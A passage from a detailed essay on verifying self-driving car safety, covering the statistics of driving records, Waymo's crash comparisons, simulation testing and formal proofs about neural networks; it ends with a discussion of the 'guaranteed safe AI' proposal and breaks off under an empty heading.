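Automated cars cause some of the change themselves. The same report advises developers to study how traffic changes when their vehicles are present, including malicious behaviour towards them. For instance, if pedestrians learn that a robotaxi always gives way, they may step into the road sooner than they would for a human driver. Recordings from human-driven cars cannot show that reaction, and recordings from a small trial may understate it because most people nearby have not yet learned how the cars behave.

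A growing fleet also meets rare events more often. If the fleet drives a million miles a week, an event that occurs once every 100 million miles will happen about every two years. At ten million miles a week, it will happen about every ten weeks, even if neither the cars nor the streets have changed.

The software also changes. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. Retraining does not always fix a known weakness either. Koopman's essay on edge cases cites a March 2026 *Wired* report that a school district had tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior harder to correct.

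The standards differ in how much uncertainty they allow at release. ISO 21448 includes monitoring and improvement during operation, but according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, it still presumes that a car is free of unreasonable risk when it first goes on sale. UL 4600 allows substantial uncertainty at that point and requires developers to track safety indicators and feed what they learn back into the design. Poddey and colleagues want developers to go further and monitor the assumptions themselves, so that a small deviation prompts a correction before anyone is hurt. They warn that if an assumption isn't monitored, engineers may discover it was wrong only through a serious accident.

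## What testing and driving records can show

Engineers can count crashes without first listing every hazard or defining good driving. A driving record reflects both known and unforeseen hazards, provided the cars have encountered them. But fatal crashes are rare, so a fleet must drive an enormous distance before its record supports any conclusion about them.

### The rule of three

Take a car that has never had a fatal accident. If its true rate is F deaths per mile and every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn) when F is small. By convention, statisticians claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below F if a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−Fn) to 0.05 and solving for the distance gives

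n = ln 20 / F ≈ 3 / F

Under the rule of three, a car must drive about three million miles without an event to show with 95% confidence that the event happens less than once in a million miles. The 95% means that a car with a true rate of once in a million miles or worse would pass this test at most about 5% of the time, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this bound to automated cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

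Aviation has a much stricter target than driving. Regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing for this would take three billion hours, or more than three centuries with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. At 25 mph, the human death rate on the road is about 2.7 in ten million hours. A target set at that rate is some 270 times less strict, but testing for it still takes 11 million hours.

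Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that duplicating the software does not avoid the need for extremely long tests. If two computers each failed once in 32,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testers could establish each computer's failure rate in about 95,000 hours. But they would also have to know that the failures are independent, and they could show that directly only by testing the pair for billions of hours.

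Aircraft makers therefore support the claim with more than tests. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the makers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, and how the design deals with them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for machine-learned components, and testing alone cannot make up for its absence.

### Failures and improvements

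A single death raises the required distance by more than half. Kalra and Paddock give a general formula for any number of failures, and it leads to these distances for the human death rate at 95% confidence:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

These distances are enough only to show that the car is no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes far more miles, because the tester has to distinguish two similar death rates. Suppose a car is 20% safer. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by chance by about 10 in either direction, so the difference of 25 is two and a half times the typical variation. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with 95% confidence.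 For a car that is 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock compare three tasks for three kinds of event:

| Task | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, without a failure, that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
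| Show that a car which is 20% safer is better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large improvement is easier to prove. If a car had a fifth of the death rate of human drivers, it would have an 87% chance of causing no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, and so of passing the test. The distance needed depends on how safe the car is, which nobody knows in advance.

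Kalra and Paddock consider their own figures optimistic because the calculations treat the rate for human drivers as known. People do not report every crash, and there are conflicting estimates of how many go unreported. The rate also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because car makers improved their vehicles, so a car that matched the 1994 rate would have been far behind human drivers by 2013.

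### What the calculation assumes

The formula counts all miles equally, but testers choose where to drive. A fleet might drive 275 million miles without a death, with 1% of those miles in snow, and then be sold to customers who drive 10% of their miles in snow. In the worst case, all the remaining risk occurs in snow. The fleet has driven only 2.75 million miles in snow, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 109 deaths per 100 million snowy miles. Averaged over all the customers' miles, the bound is about 11 deaths per 100 million, ten times what the developer would calculate from the fleet's total mileage.

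Driving records from different cars may also not be independent. A hundred cars that pass the same junction in the same weather provide less evidence than a hundred cars in different places, because the same weakness would affect every car at the junction. A power cut or a faulty map update can endanger a whole fleet in one afternoon, as happened when traffic signals went dark in San Francisco.

The formula also assumes that conditions after the test will match those during it. A clean record puts an upper bound on the total accident rate, including accidents from kinds of situations nobody has yet seen, but the bound holds only while those situations remain as rare as they were during the test.

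Finally, the system has to stay the same, which software companies rarely allow.

### What a software update does to earlier miles

Strictly speaking, miles driven with old software are evidence about a different car. After repairing the cause of a fatal crash, a developer can start a new count, which requires another 275 million miles without a death, or keep the old count and include the death, which raises the total required to 435 million miles. A developer who keeps the old miles but leaves out the death is assuming that the repair worked and did no harm elsewhere.

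If a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version accumulates 24 million miles. At the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used, about 18 reported injuries would occur over that distance, so a much more dangerous version would soon stand out. But a death would occur only about once in every four versions, so no version would accumulate enough miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths.

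In practice, developers count miles driven before a software update as evidence for the updated version, arguing that the update was harmless. Even a small doubt about that argument can double the expected death rate. If engineers are 99% sure that an update left the death rate unchanged, but see a 1% chance that it made the rate 100 times higher, the expected rate is 0.99 + 0.01 × 100, or about twice the old one. More miles with the old software cannot reduce that ratio, because the doubt is only about the update. Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses after an update in August 2025, a problem that earlier miles could not have revealed.

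### Prior confidence and conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses only the number of miles driven. An assessor who has studied the design may have good reasons to trust it before the first test, and Bayesian statistics can take them into account. The assessor assigns a prior probability to each possible accident rate, then updates these probabilities using the driving record. However, few people could justify a precise probability for every rate, and conveniently chosen priors can make almost any car look safe.

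Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), requires much less. The assessor makes one or two limited statements and then works with the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them. Applied to the human death rate F, the reasoning could run as follows:

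1. From an analysis of the design, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's rate is no more than a tenth of F.
2. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly a tenth of F if the assessor is right, because an even lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so strengthen the case for the car. If the assessor is wrong, the rate is only just above F, because that is the unsafe rate hardest to tell from a safe one.
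3. The odds in favour of the car start at 9 to 1. After n miles without a death, they are 9 × e^(0.9Fn) to 1.
4. A 95% probability corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The car reaches them after 76 million miles.

The result depends heavily on the first step:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human one | Clean miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
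| 75% | 188 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

A sceptical assessor needs more miles than the rule of three requires, and a confident one far fewer. The assessor's prior confidence must also be in a rate well below the target. Suppose the target is the human rate, and the assessor is 90% confident only that the car is no worse than a human driver. In the least favourable case, the safe and unsafe rates then sit right next to each other, on either side of the human rate. A clean record is equally likely under both, so no number of miles raises the confidence above 90%.

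The method reduces the driving required, but assessors must justify their prior confidence by analysis. In aviation, engineers can base that confidence on requirements they have traced through every line of code. No comparable analysis exists for a learned recogniser. If an assessor assigns it 90% prior confidence without justification, the 200-million-mile reduction in driving is also unjustified. Good results in simulation or with earlier versions could support some prior confidence, but someone would then have to show that the simulator is realistic or that the new version resembles the old one.

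### Bootstrapping

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini studied a more modest use of prior confidence in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021). Companies commonly start with a few cars and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. The paper models this practice mathematically, in terms of how likely the next stretch of driving is to be free of accidents given a clean record so far. The company does not have to prove a very low accident rate first.

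Let θ be the prior confidence that the car's accident rate is practically zero. If it is not, the rate is some unknown r. After n clean miles, the chance of m more is

(θ + (1 − θ)e^(−r(n + m))) / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−rn))

The assessor takes the value of r that makes this chance smallest. A very dangerous car would probably have crashed already, and a fairly safe one will probably not crash soon, so the worst case lies in between. It gives these minimum chances:

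| Prior confidence | A further 10% of the distance | The same distance again | Nine times the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 83% | 60% |

Small steps are therefore much safer than large ones, and each clean step justifies a longer one. The calculation supports cautious expansion, but it does not show that the car matches a human driver. At the human rate, a million miles pass without a death 98.9% of the time, while a company with one million clean miles and 90% prior confidence can promise only 97.4% for its second million. The formula also assumes that r stays the same, so a company needs a separate argument if it expands into a new city or changes the software between steps.

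### Robotaxi injuries

Waymo has expanded in roughly this way, and its fleet has now driven about the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its method comes from an earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

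Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. For comparison, it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeway crashes. Since busy districts have more crashes, it weights the human rate by where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police. Both counts include crashes regardless of fault.

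| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human rate as exactly known, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. In a statement of 24 September, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that "at least" 841 people had avoided injuries, but that number is the difference between 1,024 and 183, which is an estimate rather than a minimum. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure would be about 696 and the reduction 74%.

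The reduction varies a great deal between types of crash. These are the numbers of crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

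Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and ghost braking would cause more of them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often, but this result is based on only 13 crashes, and its interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. The data therefore give no sign that Waymo's cars provoke more of these crashes than human drivers do, though they do not rule out a small increase.

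### An independent check

Teoh and colleagues, who did not use Waymo's benchmark, started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and kept only crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736. They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 159 such crashes, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of them, over about 50 million miles.

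Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with a nonfatal injury, the reduction was 81% (interval 68% to 89%). The researchers' judgements about which crashes were reportable are subjective, but the crash reports support them, mentioning police involvement for 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

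The results for individual crash types and cities are uncertain because they are based on so few crashes. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists. That rate is 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's own figures, which cover more than five times the distance, show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers had. In Austin, the overall crash rate of Waymo's cars was 3% higher than that of human drivers, also from a small sample.

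The choice of comparison group makes a large difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's approach is more appropriate if those streets are dangerous for everyone, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model.

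Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate even when we compare the figures least favourable to Waymo. Its broadest count gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all cities, which is 55% below the lowest human figure, 1.49, from Teoh and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years and mixtures of cities, but the gap is too large for the choice of benchmark to explain.

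Insurance claims are evidence that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in general, and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models. Newer cars with better safety equipment therefore explain little of the difference.

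### Limits and criticism of the comparison

Part of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody in it, so there were fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. Road speeds may also matter. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this because they had no data on miles driven at each speed limit.

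Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeway crashes and crashes in which nothing touched its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, describes an SUV driver who tried to get around a Waymo car on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway, and it would also exclude a similar crash on a city street if the Waymo car was not hit. Police data have the same gap for human drivers, so the omission is fair only if both kinds of driver cause such crashes equally often.

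Critics also object to the average human driver as a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A July 2026 report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's professional drivers instead, but the researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The retracted analysis had concluded that Waymo's cars were in crashes with serious injuries or deaths 1.5 times as often as those drivers (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*).

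Even with perfect data, the result would have meant little, because it rested on three Waymo crashes. The statistical uncertainty in a count of three would alone have allowed any ratio from about 0.3 to 4.4. Miller (2026) points out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that in one of the three crashes, an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light when a Tesla hit the queue at 98 mph. The Tesla killed a person in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's safety record "encouraging" but still recommends that regulators require a comparison with professional drivers. This is reasonable, although Waymo knows of no public data on professional drivers that would support such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

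All of this concerns Waymo. Other companies do not publish the miles they drive, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA, which requires no mileage but cannot show whether crashes are rarer. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that federal data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. Waymo's total also combines every software version since the service began, so it can show that the fleet as a whole has injured fewer people but could hide a weakness in the latest version.

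### What the record shows about deaths

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued in January that the question was open. The IIHS study has since strengthened the case that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in terms of injuries on the city streets where they drive. We still don't know whether robotaxis are safer in terms of deaths.

Companies reported no fatal crashes of driverless or supervised cars in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, so it is higher than a rate of deaths would be. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have had a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes over their 50 million miles, with 1.1 expected on average.

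At the same human rate, 271 million miles of driving would produce about six fatal crashes. One fatal crash or none would show that a fleet's rate was significantly lower, but two would be slightly too many. Waymo had at least one, the crash at the red light. The company says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths, and it publishes no separate figure for them.

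The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths is indirect evidence about deaths. If the share of serious crashes that were fatal was the same for Waymo as for human drivers, deaths would have fallen by about as much. But automated cars may fail in unusual ways, and a rare failure that is nearly always fatal would hardly affect a count made up mostly of injuries. Waymo's combined category would include such deaths once they occurred, but no one could use it to predict them.

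### Simulation and importance sampling

Developers can run millions of encounters overnight in a simulator and repeat the same encounter with new software. They can also concentrate on dangerous situations, an approach called accelerated testing, but the car will then crash more often than it would on the road. Importance sampling corrects the estimated crash rate by weighting each simulated event by its frequency in real driving divided by its frequency in the test.

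Suppose that in one of every 10,000 encounters, another vehicle cuts in dangerously close, and the automated car crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The risk is 2 crashes per million encounters. A tester who simulates ordinary traffic needs 50 million encounters to see about 100 crashes.

The tester can instead make half of all simulated encounters dangerous. In 10,000 runs, 5,000 are then close cut-ins, and about 100 end in a crash. Because dangerous encounters are 5,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is 100 × (1/5,000) / 10,000, or 2 per million encounters. This estimate is as precise as the first but needs only 1/5,000 as many runs.

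Researchers have reported gains of this size. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2017) used recorded traffic from Michigan to model drivers who cut in front of an automated car. Its method was about 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than simulating ordinary driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to determine when the surrounding simulated vehicles would behave dangerously, and reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

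Such figures cover only the kinds of crash the testers anticipated. In the example, suppose the car also crashes in one of every million ordinary encounters, for a reason nobody thought of. The true risk is then 3 per million instead of 2. The 5,000 ordinary runs have only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash, so the tester will almost certainly still report 2. If one does occur, its weight is about 2, and it adds 200 per million to the estimate. The method is correct on average, but nearly every individual test underestimates the risk.

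The tester also has to know how often close cut-ins occur. If they occur three times as often as the assumed rate of once in 10,000 encounters, the crashes they cause will also be three times as frequent. That rate can come only from driving on real roads, so simulation reduces the need for recorded miles but does not eliminate it.

### From the simulator to the road

A car may also behave differently on the road than in a simulator. Many simulations give the planning software a list of objects without simulating the cameras and lidar. Volvo similarly assumed ideal sensors when it reconstructed the Tempe accident. Such a test can show that the car would have braked if it had detected the pedestrian, but not that it would have detected her.

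Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared simulation with reality in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They simulated encounters between a pedestrian and a car running the Apollo driving system, then repeated some of them on a test track with a real car and a dummy. Most of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and nearly all the safe ones remained safe. A simulator can therefore be good at finding tests worth running, but its results did not match the track closely enough to predict a precise accident rate there.

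To address the lack of data on deaths, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat fatal human mistakes. But the test leaves out failures that only an automated car would cause, such as pulling over with a person trapped underneath.

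Developers can check a simulator by predicting how often the fleet will brake hard or touch another vehicle, then comparing the prediction with what happens on the road. These events are frequent enough for errors to show up within weeks. Checking predicted deaths the same way would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which simulation is meant to avoid.

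## What mathematical proof can show

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations, while a driving record covers only those a fleet has encountered. In formal verification, engineers prove that a model of the system meets a formal specification, given stated assumptions about the world.

Suppose engineers want to prove that a car travelling at up to 20 metres per second will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. They model the car as slowing by 8 metres per second every second as soon as the software commands braking. They assume that the road is dry and that the command comes at least 30 metres from the obstacle. The braking distance is at most 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres, so the car always stops in time. The proof holds for every speed in the range, including speeds nobody has tested.

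The car can still cause an accident in three ways:

- The model may differ from the car. If the real brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6 metres and hits the obstacle.
- The specification may leave out something that people want. This one does not mention the driver behind, who may be unable to stop.
- The assumptions may be false. On ice the car needs 100 metres.

A model can easily leave out part of a system. Shaw recalls that in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated its code months earlier and changed only the data. A neural network also depends heavily on data, because its weights determine what it does. A proof about a pedestrian recogniser therefore has to include the weights as well as the program that runs them.

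### A proof about two neurons

A typical artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Engineers call the last step a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Take a tiny network with one input, a brightness reading x, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, x − 3)

The network's score is a − b, and it reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. At a reading of 3, the score is 2. Engineers want to prove that the network also reports a pedestrian at every reading between 2 and 4. They can't try them all, so they calculate with the whole interval:

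1. If x is between 2 and 4, then x − 1 is between 1 and 3, and so is a.
2. x − 3 is between −1 and 1, so b is between 0 and 1.
3. The score is therefore at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

The lower bound of 0 is below the threshold, so the proof fails even though the network is safe. The calculation combined the smallest a, which occurs at a reading of 2, with the largest b, which occurs at 4. Splitting the interval in two solves the problem:

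| Reading | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

The score is at least 1 in both halves, which completes the proof. The leading verification tools use tighter bounds than simple intervals, but they also split a problem when the bounds are inconclusive.

### How large a network can be

Splitting can require a lot of computation, because each neuron whose input may be positive or negative doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that deciding whether any permitted input can produce a given kind of output is NP-complete, which means that no known method answers the question quickly in every case. The problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem, for networks with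 a single hidden layer and one output. The difficulty arises because the neurons cut off negative values. Without this cutoff, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently.

These results concern the worst case, and tools often do much better in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million:

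| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The answer stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | The answer stays the same if the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre |
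| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The answer stays the same when some or all pixels change |

The people who proposed the problems chose them to be challenging but feasible, so the 94% is not a success rate for networks in general. They often simplified the networks too. The vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The competition also included a detector based on YOLO, the same family as SMIRK's recogniser, but with a much smaller network at its core and images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

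Verification tools can also be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Even a correct proof may not hold on the computer that runs the network, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the computer rounds its numbers. An input very close to a threshold can therefore get a different answer in practice. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that separate software can check.

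### Robustness is not correct perception

Most of the competition's image problems concern robustness. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. To rule out such examples near one image, engineers prove that the network gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, ε. The two-neuron proof had this form, with a reading of 3 and an ε of 1.

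Engineers can state this property without defining a pedestrian, which makes it convenient but also limits what it can show. A network that answers "empty road" to every image is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly within the permitted change. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks trained specifically to be robust:

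| Test images | Permitted change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41% | 28% |

Making models robust to larger changes greatly reduced their ordinary accuracy. But even 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness scale. Putting on a yellow jacket changes many pixels in a pedestrian's image by far more than that, and any photograph of a wheelchair user also differs by more than that from a photograph of someone walking. Certified accuracy also depends on the test images, so the proof does not cover wheelchair users if those images include none.

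Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, conclude that robustness around individual inputs is not evidence that a whole system is robust. They suspect that some vision software may be "intrinsically unverifiable" for the properties that matter to vehicle safety. They are more hopeful about planning software, where an input can have a meaning that a single pixel lacks. For example, the five inputs to the aircraft network in the competition describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can say which advice would be wrong for a given range of inputs. Robustness checks are still useful for finding weaknesses, because a counterexample shows that a tiny change can mislead the network.

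### A closed loop with a camera

Safety depends more on whether the car stops than on whether a network labels one image correctly. A proof that the car stops has to cover the closed loop, in which each action changes what the camera sees next. No formula describes everything a camera might see, so researchers replace the camera with another neural network that generates images for each state of the car.

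Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this method to an automatic emergency brake. The car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, at up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, a perception network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image. A learned controller then sets how hard the car brakes, using that estimate and the car's true speed. Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they tried to prove that the car stops in time whatever images the generator produces.

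| Image generator | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, from earlier research | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method left 38% of the greyscale cells undecided. In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

Most of the crashes were probably unavoidable. The model's constants imply that full braking slows the car by about 7.9 metres per second every second. By a rough calculation, the car cannot stop in time from about 32% of the starting combinations, even if it brakes fully and immediately. Better perception or control could therefore have made only a few per cent more of the cells safe.

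The proofs apply to images from a generator that Akinwande and colleagues trained on frames from a driving simulator. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the generator to a real camera. They also measured the structural similarity between generated images and simulator frames, with identical images scoring 1. The colour generator scored 0.823, but the complete set of results is for the greyscale generator, which scored only 0.449.

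A more accurate network can also be harder to verify. In a separate comparison, a large attention-based perception network estimated distances with an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for a smaller convolutional network. In about ten GPU-hours, the researchers could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network but only ten with the attention-based one.

Another approach is to measure perception errors instead of modelling the camera. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates statistical bounds on the errors in different regions of a system's state space, then uses them in a proof about the system's motion. One of its two test systems is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar. The bounds may no longer hold if conditions change. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification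 and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes a "fundamental gap" between proofs of this general kind and the validity of their assumptions after deployment, and proposes a way to measure that validity.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general. A verifier would guarantee that an AI system meets its safety specification according to a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings.

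Nora Ammann, who defends the proposal in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, explains that the world model has to be sound, meaning that everything in it is true, but does not have to be complete. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its exact value. A model of a road might similarly specify only that a car can always slow by at least 2 metres per second every second. A proof based on this would cover dry roads and most icy ones, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second would always have to allow 100 metres to stop.

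Critics doubt that anyone can write world models that are both true and useful outside simple settings. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological modelling some proposals require is "wildly past the state of the art".

Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal does not explicitly include hazard analysis or the validation of requirements. This objection would apply even to a perfect verifier. Suppose the developers of a robotaxi service never consider that waiting cars could block an ambulance. Their specification will not mention ambulances. Under the proposal, the world model should include effects relevant to the specification, so it may omit ambulances too. The verifier would then correctly report that the service meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the missing steps may be implicit in the proposal, but they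 want developers to treat them explicitly.

Ammann does not fully answer this objection in her post. She says the approach is not a complete solution to AI risk, and suggests monitoring the system in operation and switching to a trusted backup if observations contradict the world model. Monitoring would be useful even if developers had a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring tests the model. A commenter's reply that it would then be "entirely pointless" is therefore unfair. However, monitoring for contradictions might not reveal a harm that nobody included in the specification.

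Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, gives a more practical answer in the comments on Ammann's post. A "gatekeeper" would sit between a powerful AI system and a DNA synthesis machine and let through only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. The board would do the hazard analysis, and the gatekeeper would enforce the result. This works where experts can list the permitted actions in advance. Nobody can list every safe manoeuvre in city traffic, so a gatekeeper for a car would need general rules and a reliable description of the scene.

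### When proofs become cheap

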